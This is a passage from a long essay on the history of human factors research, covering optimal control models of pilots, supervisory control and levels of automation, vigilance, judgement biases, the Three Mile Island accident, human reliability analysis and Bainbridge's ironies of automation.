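That is a sensible explanation, but it weakens the evidence for optimality. If many ways of dividing attention give nearly the same total, a good total doesn't show that people found the best one. Someone who settled for the first division that worked well enough could have scored the same. A designer who cares only about total performance can ignore this. But if one of the four displays shows something critical to safety, such as the distance to the ground, the error on that display matters more than the total.

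### The limits that Baron named

Baron regarded the choice of cost function as a major problem in realistic tasks. Operators may be minimising a different cost from the one the theorist wrote down. Kleinman and Baron give the example of a helicopter pilot told to keep position errors as small as possible. Tipping the aircraft sharply might achieve this best, but a trained pilot will avoid steep or rapid tilts out of habit or preference. The engineer can represent this by putting a weight on tilt in the cost function, and may have to estimate the weight from a questionnaire or by fitting the model to the pilot's behaviour.

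This freedom makes it harder to show that an operator is not optimal. In 1967 J. D. Burchfiel, Elkind and Duncan Miller compared people with an optimal controller on a simple task. They found good agreement, and explained the differences by supposing that people were minimising a slightly different cost function. Almost any discrepancy could be explained this way. The claim that operators are optimal is meaningful only if an engineer fixes the weights on one task and then tests them on another, which is why the hovering and landing studies are better evidence than a close fit to a single set of data. Inferring the cost function from behaviour also proved difficult. Duane McRuer and colleagues tried to do this for pilots in 1968, with little success according to Kleinman and Baron.

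Baron also had reservations about the theory's assumption that the operator's internal model is perfect. This assumption works quite well for trained operators but badly for novices. Suppose a learner moves to a machine that responds twice as strongly to the stick. During the 0.2-second delay, the learner commands a correction of 10 mm per second and expects it to have removed 2 mm of error, but it has removed 4 mm. The learner's next correction will be for 2 mm of error that no longer exists, and the needle may go past the centre. A standard optimal control model would not show this overshoot, because it assumes that the learner already knows the new machine.

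Experienced operators can be in the learner's position when part of a machine fails and it starts to respond differently. The assumption of a perfect internal model therefore matters for safety, because the operator's model may be wrong just when control matters most. Some engineers did allow for imperfect adaptation. Baron notes that R. F. Stengel and J. R. Broussard (1978) did so when they used the structure of the optimal control model to estimate when a pilot and aircraft would become unstable in violent manoeuvres.

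### From steering to supervising

By the late 1970s, automatic controllers were doing much of the steering while people supervised them. A supervisor may do little for hours and then have to take over. In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) found several well-developed models of people as manual controllers but no general theory of supervision. Moray extrapolated much of the account from other kinds of experiment because there was little direct research.

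The optimal control model could be adapted to model decisions because it separates estimating from acting. Its filter and predictor estimate what the machine is doing and how uncertain that estimate is. An engineer can then replace the gains that drive the stick with a decision rule. In 1971 Levison and R. B. Tanner did this for people judging whether a signal hidden in noise was within tolerance, and the predictions compared well with the results. E. G. Gai and R. E. Curry later applied a similar model to pilots monitoring an automatic landing approach, and reported good agreement between predicted and observed times to detect a failure. R. Muralidharan and Baron then modelled one operator in charge of several remotely piloted vehicles, but nobody had tested that model by experiment at the time of Baron's tutorial.

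Supervisory control also comes in degrees. Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in their 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides everything and hands the job to the computer only to carry it out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
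| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person |
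| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all |

The list describes how a designer can divide the work between person and computer, but it doesn't predict how well the person will do their part. A supervisor who checks every proposal carefully gets the same result at levels 5 and 6. If the supervisor is looking elsewhere, the proposed action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Level 5 is then safer if the computer is about to open the wrong valve, and level 6 is safer if it is about to shut down an overheating pump. A supervisor who approves everything without looking also gets the same result at both levels, but lets the computer's mistakes through. So a designer who assumes a rational supervisor has no basis for choosing between the two levels, although the choice can matter a great deal with a real supervisor.

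### How often an ideal supervisor should look

A person can read only one or two instruments closely at a time, so a supervisor has to decide where to look and when to look again. In 1966, John Senders and colleagues approached this problem with a result from communication theory, that 2W evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct a signal whose fastest component completes W cycles a second. By this rule, a supervisor needs to look every 10 seconds at a needle whose fastest component completes 0.05 cycles a second, and every 2.5 seconds if it completes 0.2.

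In their experiment, people watched four voltmeters that fluctuated at different rates and pressed a button when a voltage went too high. According to Moray, beginners scanned the meters in various ways, such as clockwise, one after another. After several hours of practice, how often they glanced at each meter came close to the theorem's prediction. They had apparently learned how quickly each needle moved, although people are not usually aware of knowing this or even of where they are looking. Senders also found that the theorem matched pilots' eye movements better than the pilots' own descriptions did.

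The result did not always hold. Moray reports that Hamilton failed to find it in a closely related task and suggested that people follow the theorem only when working near their limit. When people in an experiment by Moray and two colleagues controlled the rate at which information appeared, they settled into looking at fixed intervals instead.

The theorem also doesn't account for the consequences of missing a reading. It gives two needles that move equally fast the same number of looks, even if one shows cabin temperature and the other shows fuel. Baron and Kleinman (1969), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, avoided this by making the pattern of glances depend on the control task, so that an ideal operator looks where the information will help most.

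Sheridan brought in the cost of looking itself in 1970. If a supervisor can forecast a process for a while after each look, and if each look costs something, there is a best interval between looks. Here is a simplified example. A look takes time worth €0.50. Between looks the plant drifts from its best setting, and t minutes after a look it is losing €0.01 × t per minute. If the supervisor looks every T minutes, the average cost per minute is

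0.50 ÷ T + 0.005 × T

The cost is lowest when T is 10 minutes, at €0.10 per minute. Looking every 5 or 20 minutes costs €0.125 per minute, only a quarter more, so a supervisor who hasn't calculated the best interval can still do fairly well.

Now suppose the plant can also develop a rare fault that someone must catch within 12 minutes, and the designer left this fault out of the cost. The supervisor who looks every 10 minutes always catches it in time. The one who lapses into looking every 20 minutes hardly changes the running costs but makes the plant much less safe, because a fault that begins in the first 8 minutes after a look, as 40 per cent do, is caught too late.

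Moray also pointed out that working out the best interval, and keeping track of when it is over, is itself a task that the supervisor has to fit in. Long looks at one source also leave less time for frequent looks at others. Moray and a colleague recorded where radar operators were looking every second and found that they seldom looked at one board of written information. Once they did, there was a 69 per cent chance that they would still be looking at it a second later, probably because it held a lot of text that was hard to read. They could not attend to events on the radar in the meantime.

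### Whether Simon's idea survives the translation

Baron had reason to invoke Simon, because the modelled operator sees poorly, reacts late, has limited attention and moves imprecisely, and each of these limits has a measured size. Engineers who assumed a perfect controller would have overestimated what a pilot could do. In 1968, Elkind and colleagues used optimal control with a much simpler model of human limits. They predicted pilots' responses to within a factor of two but, according to Kleinman and Baron, predicted performance scores poorly, mainly because they had left out the remnant.

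Simon, though, was also concerned with limits on people's ability to work out what to do, and the model includes none of these. Its operator knows the equations of the vehicle and the statistics of the wind, and uses both without error. The modelled operator therefore optimises under limits rather than satisficing. The model is open to Todd and Gigerenzer's objection because each added limit makes the problem harder, yet the operator still solves it exactly.

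A defender can answer that no pilot needs to solve a matrix equation. Baron and his colleagues did not intend their model to describe how the mind works. People can learn a nearly optimal response by trial and error, over hundreds of attempts with immediate feedback, much as they learn to catch a ball. For tracking tasks, the evidence supports this answer. The same few limits, with small adjustments, account for performance on very different machines, and some of the predictions were made before they were compared with data.

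Baron calls the optimal control model normative, because it gives the best performance that an operator with certain limits could achieve. An engineer can therefore use it, like McRuer and Krendel's figures for highly practised pilots, to show that an aircraft is unflyable, but not to show that a tired or newly qualified pilot would be safe in it.

Practice is also a weaker reason to expect near-optimal behaviour from a supervisor than from a pilot at the stick. In a tracking task, the pilot sees the effect of a poor correction on the needle within a second or so, and has thousands of corrections to learn from. A supervisor who looks at a gauge too rarely usually gets no sign of the mistake, because on most days nothing goes wrong. An operator who meets a particular failure only once in a career cannot learn the best response by trial and error.

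## What experiments on attention and judgement found, 1948 to the 1980s

A supervisor watches for failures that happen too rarely to practise on. By 1961, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had shown that people monitoring for rare events start to miss them within about half an hour. The table from that year that Bekey reproduced nevertheless listed people as better than machines at this task. Other researchers went on to test how people weigh evidence and choose between risks, and found errors that slow reactions and imperfect senses could not explain.

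### Mackworth's clock test

In the 1940s Mackworth wanted to find the best length of shift for airborne radar operators. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's test, in which people watched a 6-inch pointer moving like the hand of a clock and had to press a button when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. At one step a second, about one movement in 150 required a response.

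In Mackworth's 1948 paper, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, young servicemen watched a pointer for double jumps, which were easy to spot for anyone paying attention. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Their performance recovered after a break. Psychologists call the fall in detection during a watch the vigilance decrement.

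This is hard to explain with a model that gives the operator fixed limits. An engineer using the optimal control model can represent inattention by raising the observation noise, but the model gives no reason to raise it after half an hour. Watchers who learn how rare the signals are should become more reluctant to report a doubtful one and so miss more, which may explain part of the fall. It doesn't explain the recovery after a break, because the watchers still know that signals are rare.

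The obvious remedy for declining attention is to change watchers every half hour or so, but a designer who assumes that attention is constant has no reason to do this. Missing a signal matters less if the operator may see it again, as with a radar echo on the next sweep, than if it appears only once, as some warnings do.

### Simon's case against global optimisation

Herbert Simon's 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, was an argument about the limits of calculation, not an experiment. Simon wanted to replace the "global rationality of economic man" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) with behaviour that real organisms could manage. A global optimiser has to list every option, work out the possible consequences of each, and value them all before choosing. In chess, if each position allows about thirty moves, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining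 about 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences.

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He suspected that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

Satisficing avoids the full comparison, because the chooser stops at the first option that meets the standard. In Simon's account, the standard rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are not. One of his examples was the sale of a house. Suppose the seller starts by wanting €200,000 and lowers the standard by €5,000 each week. The weekly offers are €180,000, €192,000, €191,000 and €220,000. The seller refuses the first two and accepts the third, because the standard has fallen to €190,000.

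This seller never sees the best offer, but doesn't need to forecast the offers. To predict the sale, an observer would need to know the seller's starting standard, how fast it falls and the order in which offers arrive, none of which appears in a cost function of the kind Baron and his colleagues used.

### Chips from a bag

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, compared people's judgements with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In the simplest version, a bag of poker chips is equally likely to be 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue or the reverse. The experimenter draws chips one at a time, putting each one back, and the participant estimates the probability that the bag is mostly red.

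The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A red chip is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip favours the other bag by the same factor. Bayes's theorem then gives

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

After eight red and four blue draws, the blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2.33⁴, or about 29.6. The odds began at 1 to 1, so they are now 29.6 to 1, and the probability that the bag is mostly red is 29.6 ÷ 30.6, or 0.97.

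People usually give a much lower answer. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reports an experiment in which 15 male students answered by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, stating odds aloud, or moving a pointer along a logarithmic scale of odds. The three groups behaved roughly as if the 70/30 bags had been 55/45, 56/44 and 57/43 respectively. With eight red chips and four blue, those compositions would give probabilities of only 0.69, 0.72 and 0.76.

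Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people moved less from their starting probabilities than Bayes's theorem required, and called this conservatism. It did not fade as data accumulated, and it was weaker when each chip was less informative. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes an extreme case from the same research. One colour led by 25 chips and the correct probability was above 0.9999, but people answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Rewards for accuracy improved people's estimates but did not remove the error.

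People made the same error in a task without chips. Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, showed participants dots on a simulated radar display and asked which of four states was producing them. The participants could see how likely each state was to put a dot in each sector. According to Edwards, they gave probabilities of 0.50 to 0.75 where 0.95 was correct.

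Researchers disagreed about why people were conservative. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, attributed it to the way people give their answers, since they may avoid numbers near the ends of a scale. This can be only part of the explanation, because the students who answered in odds, which have no upper limit, were still conservative. People may also have distrusted what the experimenter told them about the bags, which would be sensible in ordinary life. Edwards thought people could judge single pieces of evidence quite well but combined them badly.

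Some of the students may not have been revising probabilities at all. When the bags were 60/40, seven of the ten who answered in odds simply gave the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen. Eight red and four blue would then yield 2 to 1, when the correct odds were about 5 to 1. (Edwards left these results out of the analysis as too ambiguous.)

### Edwards's probabilistic information processing system

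Edwards complained that modern command systems handled information as Alexander the Great had, which was to "display it to the commander and let him decide." He proposed dividing the work between people and a machine in a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP. Experts judge the likelihood ratio of each report separately, and a computer multiplies the ratios together. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) set out the design for engineers.

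Suppose the odds against war start at 5 to 1, and ten reports arrive, each 1.3 times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Together, the reports multiply the odds of war by 1.3¹⁰, or 13.8. The odds become 2.8 to 1 in favour of war, a probability of 73 per cent. A commander who reads the reports one by one and dismisses each as weak evidence may never notice the change.

To test PIP, Edwards and his colleagues invented a world set in 1975, with its own politics and history. They trained students in it for about ten hours, gave them a hard examination and kept the best. The 34 who completed the experiment were in four groups. One group used PIP, and the other three combined the evidence in their heads. After about six more hours of training on their group's system, the students worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from spies, satellites and a missile-warning radar, and compared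 several possible wars with continued peace.

| What the person did after each report | Who combined the reports | Odds of war when PIP gave 99 to 1 | Strength of response compared with PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the likelihood ratio of that report (PIP) | computer | 99 to 1 | 1 |
| Revised the overall odds | person | 4 to 1 | 0.42 |
| Revised the overall probability | person | 4.6 to 1 | 0.39 |
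| Revised a fair price for insurance against war | person | 1.9 to 1 | 0.27 |

The last column gives the slope of each group's final odds against PIP's, on a logarithmic scale. The groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed, but PIP responded much more strongly. Edwards concluded that PIP was at least twice as efficient as the next best group. He used the insurance group as a stand-in for current practice, and wrote in one place that PIP was four times as efficient as that group and in another that it was five times, though the group's slope of 0.27 implies about 3.7.

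However, the invented scenarios had no correct answers. If the computer had squared every likelihood ratio before combining them, PIP would have looked twice as efficient but might have been badly wrong. Edwards acknowledged that the experiment could not show how close PIP came to the best possible performance. A smaller experiment with known answers gave stronger support, as PIP did far better than people who estimated the overall odds themselves. Its results were roughly comparable with the optimum, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

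Earlier tests elsewhere had given mixed results. In 1963 R. J. Kaplan and J. R. Newman asked people which of three targets an enemy was bombing, and a PIP-like method identified the correct target sooner than unaided judgement did. When they and Sarah Lichtenstein made the task more complicated, the method did slightly worse than unaided judgement. The participants had apparently replaced the experimenters' account of the bombing with a simpler one of their own.

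PIP also depends on the experts' errors being mostly random, so that they largely cancel when the computer multiplies the ratios. If an expert reads a true ratio of 1.1 as 1.3 every time, then after ten reports the computer displays a 73 per cent probability of war when it should display 34. Reports that are not independent cause a similar problem, because the computer may count the same troop movement twice if two reports describe it. Edwards chose mostly unrelated reports for the main test and admitted that this may have favoured PIP.

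A follow-up with 11 of the students tested whether the people judging single reports should see the computer's running total. Those who could see it responded only about 65 per cent as strongly as those who could not. To some extent they seem to have adjusted their estimates until the display showed the odds they thought right. This closed a feedback loop that the designers had meant to leave open, and people were again combining the evidence themselves. Edwards recommended hiding the total, but expected this to be hard to enforce in a real command post.

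### Heuristics, biases and prospect theory

Edwards treated people as cautious users of Bayes's theorem. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people often use rules of thumb, or heuristics, that have little to do with the theorem. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they described people judging probability by how well a case resembles a type, or by how easily examples come to mind. When estimating a number, people often start from one already at hand and adjust it too little, an effect called anchoring.

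In one demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, in front of participants and asked them what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The number on the wheel was worthless as evidence, yet it changed people's estimates a lot, which seems the opposite of conservatism. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, gives another example. Most people who are told that a student named Julie read fluently at the age of four guess that her university grades are as exceptional as her early reading. Early reading is a weak predictor of grades so many years later, so a good forecast would stay much closer to the average.

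Edwards had similarly found that, when the evidence was almost worthless, people's probabilities were usually more extreme than Bayes's theorem allowed. People may pay too little attention to how informative the evidence is, and so underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence, which would fit both sets of results. If so, a designer cannot correct an operator's judgements by multiplying them all by the same factor.

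In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between imaginary gambles, with sums in Israeli pounds. When the choice was between an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, 80 per cent of people took the 3,000. When it was between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, 65 per cent chose to try for the 4,000.

No utility function can produce both majority choices in the same person. If u is the value of a sum and u(0) is zero, the first choice implies

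u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000)

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000)

The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-four chance of getting to play. Under the consistency conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that change cannot reverse a preference, so someone who takes the certain 3,000 should also prefer the 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

In prospect theory, the value of a simple gamble is

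V = w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂)

where v measures gains and losses from a reference point, not total wealth, and w(p) is the weight a person gives to a probability p. The weights favour certainty over high probabilities and exaggerate small ones.

When Kahneman and Tversky turned the first pair of gambles into losses, 92 per cent of people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain. An operator who sees a precautionary shutdown as a certain loss, and carrying on as a chance of losing nothing, might likewise choose to carry on. But choices about imaginary money are weak evidence of what a trained operator would do.

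### Replies from Gigerenzer and Klein

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, replied that a rule should be judged by how well it fits the environment, an idea known as ecological rationality. He and his colleagues studied a rule called take-the-best, which can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. The person checks clues in order of reliability, starting with one such as whether either city is a capital. They base their answer on the first clue that separates the cities and ignore the rest.

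In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Gigerenzer's group reported a test of take-the-best on 20 sets of real data. On new cases, it was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. Regression had fitted chance features of the sample as well as its lasting patterns.

Gigerenzer also blamed some errors on how experimenters worded their questions. In 1995, he and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that people solved 16 per cent of a set of Bayesian problems correctly when the facts came as percentages and 46 per cent when they came as counts, such as "10 out of every 1,000". A designer can apply this finding by changing a display to show counts, although most answers were still wrong even in that format.

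In 1986 the American psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders chose what to do under time pressure. The researchers expected the commanders to compare two options, but Kahneman and Klein recount that they usually thought of only one. The commanders recognised the kind of fire from experience, imagined carrying out the first plan that came to mind, and used it if it seemed likely to work. If it had a flaw, they tried to fix it, and considered another plan only if they couldn't.

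This looks like satisficing, but a good commander's first idea is usually good, so little is lost by stopping there. Other researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did. The nurses could not at first explain how, but through careful interviews the researchers identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

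Klein and Kahneman disagreed partly because Klein set a lower standard for success. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions and compare them with less skilled people, while those in Kahneman's compare experts' judgements with the best that could be made from the same information. An experienced clinician can easily be more accurate than a novice but less accurate than a simple formula.

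The two men spent several years looking for the source of their differences and published the result in 2009. They agreed that people develop reliable intuition only when the environment offers valid cues to what is happening or about to happen, and when they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting largely meets these conditions, while long-term political forecasting does not. People's confidence in their intuition is a poor guide to whether it is reliable.

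### Trained operators and students

Mackworth's finding applies most directly to operators, because his watchers were servicemen doing a task modelled on radar work. The chip experiments used students who usually never learned whether their answers were right. Prospect theory was based on single choices between imaginary sums of money. These two sets of results are better evidence of how people handle an unfamiliar question than of what a practised operator does on an ordinary shift.

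But training does not remove all such errors. Edwards's students still responded weakly to the evidence after about 16 hours of preparation. In 1971, Tversky and Kahneman reported that expert statisticians, including two textbook authors, chose the wrong sample sizes when they relied on intuition, although they knew the correct rules. Kahneman and Klein also cite large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property deals.

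The two conditions help explain where practice makes a difference. In 1992 James Shanteau listed test pilots, grain inspectors and photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly. He put nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

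Edwards designed PIP for the kind of work intelligence analysts do, so his reason for helping them was sound. But to use PIP, analysts still have to know how much more often a certain troop movement precedes war than peace. They see few wars and get little feedback, so they have little chance to learn that ratio.

A formula can help even when it contains no knowledge beyond the expert's own. In 1970 L. R. Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test scores, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model applied the clinician's usual weights every time, which removed the clinician's inconsistency but kept any bias. W. M. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 comparisons between experts and formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The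 formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that formulas do better than people where cues are weak, and also in highly predictable settings, where people fail through lapses of attention. They still wanted people to supervise the formulas, but warned that supervisors tend to become passive and less vigilant, a problem they linked to automation bias.

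An operator may meet both conditions for skilled intuition in routine work but not in an emergency. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports. Years of fighting ordinary fires had given them good reason to trust their judgement, but no opportunity to learn how that building would behave.

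## Reactor operators and the study of human error, 1979 to the 1990s

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. Within five minutes the operators, following a rule they had learned in training, cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core later melted. They held licences, were paying attention and wanted to protect the plant.

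### The accident from the control room

A reactor of this type keeps its cooling water under such high pressure that the water stays liquid far above its usual boiling point. A tank called the pressuriser holds a cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. If the pressure still climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank lets some steam out.

The relief valve opened when the pumps stopped, as it should have, but it stuck open instead of closing about ten seconds later, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the valve's light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position, so the operators were working open loop even though the display appeared to give them feedback.

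As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. The operators saw the pressuriser filling up. They had no gauge for the water in the reactor, so they used the level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small disturbance can cause a damaging jump in pressure. They shut off one emergency pump and reduced the flow from the other. But the system was actually losing water. The pressure was so low that water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser.

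Some readings did indicate that the valve was open. The pipe leading away from it was at about 140°C, and the emergency procedure listed anything above 93°C as a sign of an open valve. But the operators were used to high readings there, because that valve or another one had been leaking slightly. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main console. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The leak stopped after two hours and 22 minutes, when someone closed a backup valve. Most accounts credit a shift supervisor who had just arrived.

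President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it also found poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and concluded that with such deficiencies an accident like this one was bound to happen eventually.

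One of those incidents happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The core was unharmed because the reactor was running at low power and the operators closed the backup valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by March 1979. Since two crews at different plants made the same error for the same reason, the error looks much more like bias than noise.

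### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, distinguished two kinds of error in 1981. In a slip, a person intends the right action but does something else. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. The operators who cut the emergency cooling made a mistake in this sense, because they meant to cut it.

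The accident at the plant probably involved a slip as well. Two valves that should have been open were closed, blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators for eight minutes. Workers had apparently closed them for a test two days earlier and forgotten to reopen them, though the Kemeny Commission could not establish this for certain. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed.

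In a 1983 paper, Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, divided behaviour into three levels according to how much thought it takes. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic, like adjusting a valve to hold a water level steady. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule. At the knowledge-based level, the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works. The operators were acting at the rule-based level when they treated a high water reading in the pressuriser as the cue for a familiar action. To see that the reading was misleading, they would have had to ask why the water level was rising while the pressure fell.

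James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, combined these ideas in his book *Human Error* (1990). He used "slip" for failures of attention and "lapse" for failures of memory, and placed both at the skill-based level. He divided mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. The table applies the three schemes to the plant. (The first row is hypothetical.)

| Action or omission | Norman | Rasmussen | Reason | Possible remedy |
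|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the wrong one of two similar switches | slip | skill | slip | switches that look and feel different |
| Leaving the backup water valves closed after a test | slip | skill | lapse | a checklist and lights that nothing can cover |
| Cutting emergency cooling because the pressuriser was filling | mistake | rule | rule-based mistake | training on a high level combined with low pressure |
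| Failing to work out that water was boiling in the reactor | mistake | knowledge | knowledge-based mistake | a gauge for the water in the reactor |

A designer can model slips as random error added to a sound plan, much as the optimal control model represents an unsteady hand. This doesn't work for a rule-based mistake, because the operator carries out a faulty plan perfectly and will probably do the same next time.

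Even slips are not entirely random. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook recall that investigators in 1947 blamed pilots for a series of military crashes, reasoning that other pilots flew the same aircraft safely. The psychologist Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones then studied the cockpits and found that pilots quite often misread certain instruments or used the wrong control, especially when they were busy. Changing the displays and controls changed how well the pilots performed.

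Reason drew a similar conclusion about accidents in general. In a passage quoted by Woods and Cook, he wrote that "operators tend to be the inheritors of system defects". Cook and Woods (1994) took up his distinction between the "sharp end" and the "blunt end" in *Operating at the Sharp End*. People at the sharp end work directly with the process, while those at the blunt end, such as managers, regulators and designers, determine the others' resources and constraints. At Three Mile Island, the operators who cut the cooling were at the sharp end, and the people who had wired the valve's light to the command were at the blunt end.

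### Human reliability analysis

Engineers who estimate how often a plant will fail need probabilities for people's errors as well as for broken pumps. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) provided the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The final version of the handbook followed in 1983. An analyst breaks a job into steps, draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step, gives each failure a probability, and combines the probabilities along the branches. The analyst can raise a probability to allow for conditions such as stress or a confusing display.

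Suppose an operator makes a certain error 3 times in 1,000, and a second person who checks the work also fails 3 times in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail 0.003 × 0.003 of the time, or 9 times in a million. But a checker who stands beside the operator, reads the same panel and expects a colleague to be right is not independent. As Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, THERP's formulas for this all have the same form:

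chance of a second failure, given the first = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the chance of the second failure on its own, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence by judging, for example, how close the two tasks are in time and space.

| Dependence | a | Chance that the checker fails after the operator has | Double failures per million jobs |
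|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.003 | 9 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.053 | 159 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.145 | 436 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.502 | about 1,500 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

With high dependence, the checker catches only half of the errors, and both people fail about 1.5 times in 1,000. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of both failing by a factor of about 167. The operators on shift at Three Mile Island had all learned the same rule about the pressuriser, so their agreement was poor evidence that cutting the cooling was right.

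According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the values of a, and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made first estimates using data from students who started up a simulated reactor. Professional operators hardly ever erred on such a simple simulator. The estimated degrees of dependence were between 20 and 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions by the same person.

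These estimates are very uncertain. In one pair, the first action failed in two of 15 runs, and the second also failed in one of those two, which gives a value of about 50 per cent. A different outcome for the second action in one of those two runs would have made it zero or 100. Every listed pair had at least one double failure, which pushes the estimates up. The NRC published a newer model in 2021, in which analysts work out how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. Yang and Park report that the field still relies on the THERP equations.

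THERP suits slips and lapses better than mistakes. An operator who forgets to reopen a valve 3 times in 1,000 behaves somewhat like a component with a known failure rate. But the chance that a crew will cut the cooling depends almost entirely on whether the level is misleading and what the crew has learned about it. An analyst can estimate that chance only after someone has thought of the situation.

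### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

If people fail this often, a designer may want to automate their work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied process control, the running of plants such as refineries and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automation can make the operator's part in a system harder and more important.

Bainbridge began with the designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to get rid of them. Designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often an arbitrary collection with little support.

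One of those tasks is taking over by hand when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without practice, so an operator who has only monitored the automation for years may be inexperienced again. Such an operator acts, waits for the result, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. A takeover also calls for more skill than usual, because it usually happens when something is wrong.

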